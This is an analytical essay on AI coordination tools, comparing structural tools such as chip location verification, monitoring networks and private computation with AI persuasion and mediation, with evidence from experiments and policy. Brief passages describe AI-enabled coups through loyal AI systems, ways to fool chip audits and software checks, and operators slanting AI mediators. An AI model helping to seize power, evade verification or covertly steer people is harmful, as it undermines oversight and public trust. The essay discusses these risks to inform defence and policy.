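
Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* in 2026. The paper describes AI tools for negotiation, arbitration, matchmaking and confidential monitoring, and lists three ways they could do serious harm.

- Large companies, including AI developers, could collude against the rest of society.
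- A small group could plot a coup.
- Selfishness and crime could increase, because automated enforcement would replace social arrangements that reward people for treating others well.

Coordination tools could also help people plotting a coup, for the same reason they could help a cartel. Plotters normally fear that one of them will inform on the others, and a tool that lets them bind or monitor each other reduces that fear. But a would-be dictator may not need such a tool. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so that even one person could seize power. Tools for coordinating people would then be more useful to those trying to resist him than to him.

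Forethought still favours building some coordination tools, for three reasons. The benefits are very large, and society may need the tools to manage advanced AI safely and to organise against their misuse. Others will build them anyway, probably with less care. And some versions, such as tools that help a group reach decisions in the open, seem to offer little scope for abuse.

The second reason is weakest for confidential monitoring, one of the confidential tools that worry Forethought most. Forethought expects commercial incentives to be less sufficient for monitoring than for negotiation or arbitration, and wants philanthropists and governments to help pay for it. If companies would not build such a tool without that money, funders can't justify it by saying that it is coming anyway. They have to show that the particular design does more good than harm.

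### Whether shared gains in cooperation help everyone

Dafoe and colleagues offer a more general reason for optimism. They hypothesize that large and widely distributed gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off overall, and they give three arguments for this "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial".

Cooperation benefits the people cooperating by definition, and harm to outsiders is a second-order effect that can still be large. Suppose 100 customers value a product at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100 above its cost. If firms compete and sell at cost, the customers gain $5,000 in total. If the firms form a cartel and add $50 to the price, half of the customers stop buying. The firms earn $2,500 and the customers' gain falls to $1,250, so the customers lose $3,750, one and a half times what the firms gain.

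The argument therefore depends on the outsiders getting the tools too. If the customers could organise, they might pay the firms $3,000 to sell at cost again. Both sides would prefer this to the cartel, and the total gain would return to $5,000. But the customers would keep only $2,000 of that, leaving them much worse off than before anyone had the tools.

The second argument is that gains in coercive skill cancel out, as when two chess players both train and neither wins more often. This assumes that both sides get the tools at about the same time and use them equally well. Even then, binding threats may not cancel out. When Rosa and Karl could both make them, both ended up poorer on average.

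Dafoe and colleagues say the argument is strongest for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, and observe that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction. But few governments have nuclear weapons, and an attacker would know whom to expect retaliation from. Deterrence is much weaker against a blackmailer whom nobody can identify.

The third argument is historical. Cells joined into organisms and tribes into states, and larger cooperative groups seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or warring ones. This assumes that outsiders can eventually join the group. Dafoe and colleagues also think that competition between groups plausibly drove these changes, so the record is partly one of larger groups defeating smaller ones, and it gives little evidence of how the losers fared.

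They present the hypothesis as a baseline and call for research into when it holds. It looks most plausible for tools that reach everyone affected at once, and least plausible for confidential tools that a few firms adopt before their customers or regulators do.

### Broad access, visible records and limits on proof

Wider access helps most when the same tool can find a weakness and fix it. Forethought gives the example of a program that looks for loopholes in constitutions and company rules. A few people with sole access could use it to take control of an institution, but if everyone had it, members could close the loopholes first. Equal access doesn't bring equal benefits, though, because, as Forethought notes, small groups with a clear common interest already find it easier to organise than large ones. Six cement makers, for example, will agree on terms much sooner than a million house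 buyers.

According to *Detecting Cartels*, investigators find cartels either through evidence of communication, such as a member's confession or documents that turn up during a merger, or through suspicious patterns in prices. An AI negotiator that runs in a sealed chip and deletes its records would remove much of the evidence of communication. Lawmakers could require such services to keep an encrypted log that a competition authority can open with a court order, but an authority able to open every log could also spy on lawful business. Forethought describes this dilemma for matchmaking tools, where widely available data makes surveillance easier and complete privacy makes collusion easier, and says it doesn't know how best to resolve it.

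AI companies already face this question. ProMarket warned in 2026 that a coalition of AI firms formed to defend against the security risks of advanced models must not become a front for an illegal cartel, and called for regulatory oversight. A regulator could not tell a defensive coalition from a cartel by the firms' monitoring equipment, and would have to look at what the firms had agreed to limit.

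Designers can also restrict what participants learn about each other. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that industry-wide totals help a cartel less than figures for each firm, because totals don't reveal who cheated, and that even figures for each firm may not help if they arrive late enough. The Boston wage study publishes averages, so it is safer in this respect than a shared database of each firm's pay. Buyers can slow retaliation by ordering in bulk, as the US government has done with vaccines. Bulk orders make each contract worth more to a firm that undercuts its rivals and give those rivals fewer chances to punish it.

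Bans on proof need to be selective, however. They can protect voters and small donors from people who might buy or threaten them, but they could also protect cartels. If cartel members used messages that nobody could later authenticate, an informer would have little to show a prosecutor, and the cartel's customers would lose one of their best protections.

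## Adoption, hardware and institutions as bottlenecks

Danish farmers first traded sugar beet contracts through private computation in 2008, about twenty years after cryptographers showed it was possible in principle. Slow early protocols explain part of that gap, and private proofs about large AI models still take a lot of computing. But for many structural tools, the main delay now comes from building them into equipment, finding an institution to run them, and getting enough parties to want them, rather than from the science.

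### Proving where a chip is

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Catching smugglers has become the first large practical use for verification features on AI chips.

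The basic way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies to trusted servers. Modern chips can also sign their replies with a secret key, so that a chip in Malaysia can't answer for one in Shenzhen. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researchers have demonstrated this on Nvidia's H100. Each 0.2 milliseconds of unexplained delay widens the estimate by about 30 kilometres. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

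Nvidia announced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. A program on the customer's servers reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery. It has given no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not disclosed any penalties.

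So the software went from announcement to compulsory use for some customers in about a year, at least on paper. Reluctance seems to have caused the longer delay. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory chip tracking "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored a bill to require it, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster admits Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company didn't respond to the magazine's questions. But its announcement in November makes his account easier to believe.

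### What the law would require, and when

Foster's Chip Security Act dates from 2025, and by November 2026 the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported growing momentum as Nvidia came under scrutiny over its dealings with a Singapore firm. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders cleared the act for the final package in early December. Congress had not yet voted on that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

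The deadlines in the table come from a version that Huizenga, the Republican sponsor, offered to the House in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), so the final deadlines may differ.

| Time after enactment | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 2027 | The Commerce Department recommends security mechanisms to Congress |
| 270 days | September 2027 | It publishes draft rules |
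| 1 year | December 2027 | Exported AI chips must have a security mechanism |
| 2 years | December 2028 | It reports on whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to 2 more years | December 2030 | It may make the stronger mechanisms compulsory |

The May 2025 version allowed 180 days for the basic requirement, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, who has no legal training, blames industry pressure for the change but offers no direct evidence. The department could act before the deadlines.

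A "security mechanism" under this text doesn't have to involve any technology on the chip. Periodic audits count, and so do regular statements from a reliable American company that it still controls the chips. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips to replace any that are missing.

Huizenga's text also doesn't direct the department to demand physical changes to chips, or features such as a kill switch for disabling them remotely. The lack of a kill switch limits the tool's use for coercion. The tool can be introduced sooner if chips don't need physical changes, but it is also easier to fool. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes in its paper *The Chip Security Act* that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, which would probably need significant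 further research. It argues that software checks would still deter large smuggling projects, because the smugglers would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That deterrent would be weaker if one method of extracting a signing key worked on every chip of a given model.

Opponents worry that location checks would give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips, which is the argument of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The seriousness of this risk depends on the design, since a check that reuses the chip's existing signing feature adds less new code to attack than a separate tracking system. But either one takes time to test, and hardware mistakes are much harder to correct than software mistakes.

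The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the work would take ten extra full-time staff and $12 million up to 2031. Those staff would write rules, process licences and look for unlicensed exporters. Unlike the staff in Shavit's scheme, they would not inspect data centres.

### How many chips could carry the features

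Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped about four million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and six million of the newer Blackwell generation, counting each Blackwell package as two chips. That makes about seven million packages, of which the tool would cover between 1% and 2%. Nvidia has sold many more since. The covered chips belong to customers who agreed to install the software, so few are likely to be smuggled.

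Nvidia could extend the tool much further, because it works on Hopper, Blackwell and the latest generation, Vera Rubin. But TecnoAndroid reports that it uses cryptographic attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the owner of a Hopper chip might be able to feed it false data. The tool does not cover older Nvidia chips or chips from other makers, including Chinese ones.

The proposed law would also leave large gaps. It exempts chips inside the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI computing power. Its main requirement applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in a foreign data centre might therefore never need a mechanism if it stays there, though the department could still ask where it is.

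Rapid growth would close part of the gap. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a reliable verification feature, older chips would make up at most 50% of the stock one year after the feature became universal in new chips, and 12.5% after three years.

Chips that have already been sold remain usable. If 450,000 smuggled chips are enough for one or two leading supercomputers of early 2026, the roughly seven million packages that Nvidia had sold by October 2025 are enough for at least fifteen. An agreement that limits only the very largest training runs could ignore these chips after a few years, but one that bans runs above a fixed size could not, because old chips could still do the forbidden work. That second kind of agreement would need owners to register or scrap their chips, or human inspectors to find them.

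A feature that requires new circuits takes longer to arrive. Engineers typically finalize a chip's design a year or more before the chip goes on sale, and a complete design takes two to three years. If Congress waited for the Commerce Department's December 2028 report and no one began design work before then, the first chips with new tamper-proof parts might reach customers around 2031.

### A monitoring network without a treaty

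Governments finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has not taken effect because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed the treaty. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

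The states that signed set up a commission in Vienna to build the monitoring network before the treaty took effect. They planned 170 seismic stations, 11 stations to detect sound in the oceans, 60 to detect low-frequency sound in the air and 80 to sample the air for radioactive particles, with 16 laboratories to analyse the samples. Engineers had certified just over 300 of these 337 facilities by 2025.

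North Korea's first test, in October 2006, was very small, and the network was then little more than half built. More than 20 of its seismic stations still recorded the explosion, and two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada found traces of radioactive xenon in the air. The network also recorded North Korea's five later tests, the last in 2017.

The sensors therefore work, and governments pay for them, even though the treaty isn't in force. But the council of 51 states that would act on the readings doesn't exist yet. If the treaty took effect, a state that suspected a test could ask for an on-site inspection, and the council would have 96 hours to decide, with at least 30 votes needed to approve it. Until then, inspectors have no right to visit a suspected test site. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after each test, which is more than it did over the plutonium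 in 1993, but the tests continued.

This record offers some encouragement for building AI verification early, because detection equipment can be ready before a political opening comes. It also shows how long the opening can take. The network can monitor states from abroad, another advantage that AI verifiers would lack. An earthquake station in Canada can detect an explosion in Korea, but nothing in Canada can detect what a computer in Korea is calculating, so an AI network would need consent from the states it was watching.

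Working together on verification can itself help win consent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but for years neither ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site. The treaty came into force in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. The experiment was not the only cause, since better relations between the two countries made both the experiment and the treaty easier. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a precedent for joint research on AI verification.

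Private agreements need institutions too. An AI arbitrator is of little use if the loser can ignore its ruling, and courts in most countries enforce arbitrators' awards only within limits set by law. French law, for example, requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only on paper. Human arbitrators review its work before an award is final, which makes the process somewhat slower but produces a ruling that courts already know how to enforce.

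### Who pays for a tool that helps everybody

Forethought doubts that commercial incentives alone will be enough to fund confidential monitoring, because it may need a large upfront investment while its benefits spread widely. It also expects governments and diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than companies do. Some of the tools may need a lot of computing power, so by default they would help wealthy users first.

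An example with invented numbers shows how both features get in the way. Suppose a monitoring system costs $300 million and would be worth $100 million to each of ten governments if they had a treaty. Together they would gain $1 billion, but none would pay for the system alone. Now suppose they think there is only a 20% chance of a treaty. The system is then worth an expected $20 million to each and $200 million to all ten, which is less than it costs, so they won't build it even together. The chance of a treaty may itself be low because nobody can monitor one. The states that signed the test ban avoided this problem by agreeing on the terms first and sharing the cost of the sensors before the treaty bound anyone.

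A government can also reward early users. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that accurate location reports would let chip owners prove they haven't passed chips to forbidden buyers, which would make it easier to comply with export rules. In his text, Huizenga asks officials whether countries could get easier access to chips with such features. Owners would then gain from these features even if nobody else used them.

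### Tools that need a willing counterpart

Most structural tools don't help a lone user. A firm whose negotiating agent can use a sealed chip to prove facts gains nothing if the other side won't accept the proof. Suppose a firm makes 50 deals a year, the tool saves it $200 on each deal where the other side also has it, and a subscription costs $2,000 a year. If a share p of other firms use the tool, the firm saves 50 × $200 × p = $10,000p a year, which exceeds the subscription cost only when p is above 20%.

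Below that share, users cancel until no one uses the tool, although every firm would save $8,000 a year if all of them had it. If a tenth of firms signed up and deals paired firms at random, both sides would have the tool in only 1% of deals.

A chat assistant spreads differently because it is useful to its first user. OpenAI counted more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, less than three years after its release. A salesman can ask such a system how to persuade a hesitant customer without the customer having to install anything or agree to its use. Negotiators therefore get AI with social-cognitive skills sooner than they get the tools that would make those skills matter less. But the customer can ask the same system whether the salesman's claims make sense.

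One powerful party can break the deadlock by making its partners use a tool, as Nvidia is doing with its foreign customers. This is fast, but the checking goes in only one direction. Fleet Intelligence sends data to an American company and helps customers through US government audits, but it doesn't show Chinese officials what American data centres are doing. It may even make them more suspicious. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing calls in the US Congress for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chip had back doors.

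Rivals adopt a tool more readily when each of them benefits from it individually. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the Americans could do this because they too would benefit from fewer accidents, and because the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Few tools for checking AI are likely to be as simple.

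### What more capable AI could speed up

More capable AI would remove some of these delays and leave others mostly as they are.

| Task | What AI could do faster | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols and contracts | Write code and proofs that a simple program can check | Agreeing on what the code should do |
| Inspections | Read training records, compare them with declarations and pick out suspicious sites | Getting inspectors through the gate |
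| Chips | Design and test new circuits | Making the chips, and replacing those in use |
| Treaties | Draft texts and search for terms that every side would accept | Ratification, and a record of promises kept |

If AI does a share s of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes

1 − s + s/k

of its original time. Suppose a verification scheme would take five years, with two for research and software and three for manufacturing, legislation and negotiation. Here s is 0.4, and with k = 10 the scheme takes 64% of the original time, or 3.2 years. Even infinitely fast research would leave three years. If 90% of the work on a persuasive chatbot is research and software, the same AI would cut its development to 19% of the original time. The more AI accelerates research, the further ahead the chatbot gets.

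One could reply that capable AI would shorten the other three years as well. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) comes closest to making this case. It recommends looking for ways to use very cheap AI thinking to get around other bottlenecks, such as having AI systems explore a huge number of possible agreements and assess how each potential coalition would view them. AI systems could also serve as arms inspectors that don't leak secrets. Some work that is expensive now may become so cheap that it makes sense to wait.

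Hardware is still slow to build. A batch of advanced chips spends about three months in the factory, and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, announced a plant in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Software has already replaced new hardware for tracking chips, and AI might extract enough information from power readings and satellite images to make some other new hardware unnecessary. If robots eventually build factories, manufacturing could also speed up a great deal.

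The case for waiting is weaker for anything that needs time to earn trust. A government that distrusts a human inspector from a rival state has no better reason to trust an AI inspector that the rival trained. Forethought itself recommends building trusted brands and preparing important institutions to adopt these tools early. An AI could also speed up ratification by persuading legislators, but that would mean using social-cognitive skill, with its dangers, to support a structural tool.

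Legislatures can move quickly when they want to. In the summer of 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in under two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty was in force by October. They managed this by leaving out underground tests, because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to police those and the Soviets would allow no more than three. Better sensors might have made the inspections unnecessary, and AI could give that kind of help. But by the time the sensors existed the crisis had passed, and the treaty that covers underground tests still can't take effect until nine more governments ratify it.

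## Should structural tools be developed ahead of social skills?

AI's social skills tend to spread before structural tools because a persuasive chatbot needs only one user, while most structural tools need a willing counterpart. Differential technology development aims to correct such imbalances by giving risk-reducing technologies a head start. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the principle in his book *Superintelligence*, having earlier warned in *Existential Risks* (2002) that accelerating progress might be bringing humanity to a critical phase. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Differential technology development* that the principle could guide research funding and regulation.

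A risk-reducing technology may defend people against a dangerous one, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. It may also make the dangerous one safer, as seat belts do for cars, or replace it, as wind power can replace coal. The idea may be very old. According to Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, the Mohist school in China's Warring States period spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped besieged cities, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical.

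For tools that aid agreement, the argument has five premises.

1. Structural tools help parties to reach and keep agreements.
2. They do little to help anyone manipulate.
3. Social-cognitive skill helps with both agreement and manipulation.
4. People can change the order in which the two arrive.
5. Structural tools are useful without strong social skills.

If all five hold, effort should go into structural tools first.

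### How much structural tools help, and whom

The treaty record suggests that structural tools help, but it can't show how much, because governments that admit inspectors mostly want a deal already and would have reached some of their agreements anyway. Tewolde and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by comparing the same AI models with and without contracts. The models cooperated far more with contracts, but enforcement was perfect and free. Structural tools don't help when a ruler wants a war or when nobody can check a fact.

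Whether these tools also help people do harm depends on the tool and the harm. The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each finished tool helps someone with bad intentions, compared with not having it.

| Tool | Persuasion or deception | Coercion | Collusion | Spying | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Hosts can stage a visit, and inspectors can be spies |
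| Monitoring built into chips | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Whoever can switch off a rival's chips can threaten to do so |
| Certified test results | High | Low | Low | Low | Whoever picks the test can mislead people with true results |
| Secure multi-party computation | Low | Low | Medium | Low | A cartel could check its members' sales without exposing them |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | If a voter can prove her vote, her landlord can demand the proof |
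| Sealed chips | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | They hide plots from outsiders but may not hide secrets from the machine's owner |
| AI judges and mediators | High | Low | High | High | They hold both sides' secrets, and someone can fool or slant them |
| Rules that reward truthful bids | Low | Low | High | Medium | They can make a bidding ring stable, and they record what each bidder would pay |
| One-sided commitment devices | Low | High | Medium | Low | A binding threat that works costs nothing to carry out |
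| Contracts that need everyone's consent | Low | Medium | High | Low | Outsiders have no say, and an earlier threat can dictate the terms |
| Smart contracts | Medium | High | High | Low | They enforce threats and bribes without a court, and few users can read them |
| Programs that read each other's code | Low | High | High | Medium | Published code can carry a threat, support a cartel or reveal a seller's lowest price |
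| Secret ballots and other bans on proof | Low | Low | Medium | Low | They stop vote buyers but could leave an informer without evidence |

Among the structural tools, only certified test results and AI judges rate high for deception, so the premise that such tools add little to manipulation holds for most of them. Certified test results are risky when an interested party chooses what to certify, and an independent tester can reduce that risk. AI judges are risky because they put social skill inside a structural tool.

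Even if structural tools deceive nobody, that isn't enough to justify developing them first, because they can still make threats credible or hold a cartel together. A general-purpose commitment device is structural, but it is suspect by the standard Clifton and Martin proposed in their Cooperative AI Foundation seminar, because it doesn't robustly improve social welfare. Forethought likewise worries that commitment tools could set off a race to extort, or lock in choices before humanity is wise enough to make them. The case for developing structural tools first is therefore strong for verification and private computation, but weak for devices that can bind their owner to anything.

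### What AI can already do to opinions

The strongest evidence that AI's social skills could be dangerous comes from four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was human. They compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

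| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
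| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Most of these people could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters' results, although they wrote more and made more factual claims afterwards.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that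 partner's claims that were wrong.

These results suggest that an AI can out-persuade a champion debater by quickly producing many plausible claims, without any special insight into the listener. They also suggest a structural defence in which platforms limit the speed and length of an AI's messages. Such limits would remove the AI's advantage in a single conversation, but it could still hold a million conversations at once. The limits would also deprive people of useful information when the AI's claims are true.

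The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants talked either to the model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. One conversation may therefore matter little in the long run unless it comes just before a vote or a signature. The participants were paid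 volunteers typing to strangers, so the results may not carry over to face-to-face negotiations or to people who already know and trust each other.

### Mediators that predict what people will accept

The evidence that social skill also helps people agree comes mainly from AI mediators. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built one such mediator, the Habermas Machine, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

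1. About five people each privately write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A program combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and picks the winner. The system repeats this to produce several statements, which the group then ranks.
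5. Each person privately criticises the group's favourite, and the system uses the criticisms to write new versions.

In one experiment, one member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional.

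The machine also reduced division. After the discussions, the gap between the majority's and minority's shares of a group grew by about eight percentage points on average across three sets of groups, so the groups moved closer to agreement. For comparison, the gap in a group of five grows from 20 points to 60 when a three-to-two split becomes four to one. The gap didn't change among people who only read each other's opinions. Groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement, according to an exploratory analysis, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

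The follow-up essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. The system got its results largely by predicting what each person would accept. A dishonest operator could use the same predictions to discard every draft that was bad for his client and show the group the most acceptable of the rest. The participants would vote freely and might be pleased with the result, much as the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example makes a reasonable decision on evidence that the prosecutor selected.

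Tessler and colleagues checked for slant in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75% after the discussions, while views on Brexit didn't change. Groups whose statements leaned towards one side were not significantly more likely to move that way. These results are reassuring about the machine as its makers ran it, but they don't show what an operator could do by slanting it on purpose.

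Later work has found both more benefit and more steering. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) found that AI reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did. The AI also sent more messages proposing trade-offs, though the evidence that this produced better deals was only marginally significant. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested a single scenario, in which an AI that prepared people for mediation inferred their preferences with 36% less error than human mediators did.

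Better discussion doesn't always lead to better decisions. In an experiment reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final choices.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided real money between charities. AI facilitators shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, even where the overall level of agreement didn't change, so measuring agreement alone would have missed the shift. AI can also influence outcomes without acting as a mediator. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several popular families lean in particular directions when they draft or improve people's texts on contested topics. Its simulations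 suggest that a social network can amplify this bias.

Social skill helps with both agreement and manipulation, and the same component of it can serve both. So far, the measured gains in agreement and the measured steering are both modest.

### Whether anyone can change the order

Persuasive AI already exists, so it is too late to develop every structural tool first. Hackenburg and colleagues used commercial models that they instructed, but did not specially train, to persuade. This supports the view that social skill comes with general language ability. If it does, cooperative AI researchers who decline to work on social skill will hardly delay it, and only a slowdown in general AI development would.

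Delay also needs wide agreement. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous skill, and each independently had a 90% chance of keeping a promise to wait. All ten would keep it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). One funder can speed up a verification project without anyone else's agreement. Forethought makes this point about AI tools in general, and adds that when AI improves quickly, even a small speed-up could mean that a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses.

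How much a funder can speed up a technology depends on the market. Forethought thinks extra effort might bring forward an obviously profitable application by only a few weeks or months, but a neglected one by many months or even years. Confidential monitoring of agreements is closer to the neglected kind, while persuasive chatbots attract plenty of investment, so the same money should make more difference to monitoring.

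Forethought suggests building data sets and tests that AI developers can aim at. For example, a public collection of genuine and faked training records would let researchers measure how well a program catches fakes, which Shavit's scheme needs and doesn't yet have. Manufacturing chips and ratifying treaties would still cause delays, but the software would be ready when a political opening came.

Choosing what to speed up requires some foresight. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that people might have struggled to see the importance of seat belts before the first car accidents. Problems with verification are easier to foresee, because inspectors have already been deceived, expelled and used as cover for spies. Problems with AI agents that bind themselves to threats are harder to foresee, because nobody has yet seen this happen on a large scale.

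Restraint can still make a difference where a skill needs special training. Tessler and colleagues found signs that their mediator, trained on thousands of people's opinions and rankings, outperformed a larger and newer model that had only received instructions. A team can therefore partly control how soon others get the skill by deciding whether to collect and publish such data.

### Agreements that need someone to understand people

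A cryptographic protocol can find a deal only on the issues that somebody has thought to include. Suppose a woman wants at least £500,000 for her house and a buyer will pay at most £480,000. A protocol that privately compared their limits would correctly report that no deal is possible. But if someone asked her why she needed £500,000, she might explain that she had to rent a flat until her new home was ready. If the buyer let her stay until then, she might accept £475,000.

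People must also put the terms into words that both sides understand, and win the consent of those who have to live with them. This is a serious objection to the premise that structural tools are useful without strong social skills, but it is weakened by the fact that people already have a good deal of social skill. Human negotiators worked out the INF Treaty's limited inspections. The organisers of the Danish auction understood why farmers didn't want Danisco to see their bids, and the three servers that handled those bids needed no social skill. Structural tools rely on somebody's social skill, but they don't usually require AI systems to have more of it.

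The objection is stronger when thousands of people have to agree. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, but that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. It therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Such a representative has to know what its user wants, and that knowledge would also be very useful to anyone trying to manipulate the user.

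Structural tools also do little when people disagree about values rather than doubt each other's facts or promises. Inspectors can't settle what the voting age should be. An AI mediator may help, though some critics doubt that it should aim for agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe argues that a system built to maximise consensus conflicts with Habermas's theory, which doesn't treat consensus as the goal to steer deliberation towards.

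Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that rules that reward honesty also have to rule out some worthwhile deals, so people will still want mediators that can read people. Developers could put such a mediator inside a structure that limits the harm it can do. In a system like the Habermas Machine, participants could add their own drafts so that the operator doesn't control the whole list. A sealed log could record discarded drafts for an auditor to check later. Two mediators from rival companies could work on the same dispute, and a large difference between their proposals would prompt a closer look. None of these precautions requires the designer to be good at influencing people. They need to exist before governments and companies start using AI mediators for important decisions, which is more achievable than having every structural tool ready before AI becomes socially skilled.

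### What to build, study or leave alone

Several research programmes agree that some technologies should come first but disagree about which. Dafoe and colleagues, who are optimistic about broad gains in cooperative ability, support research on understanding and communication as well as on commitments and institutions. Evidence on AI persuasion gives some reason to doubt that the gains will be broad, because whoever controls the best models could have a large advantage for a while.

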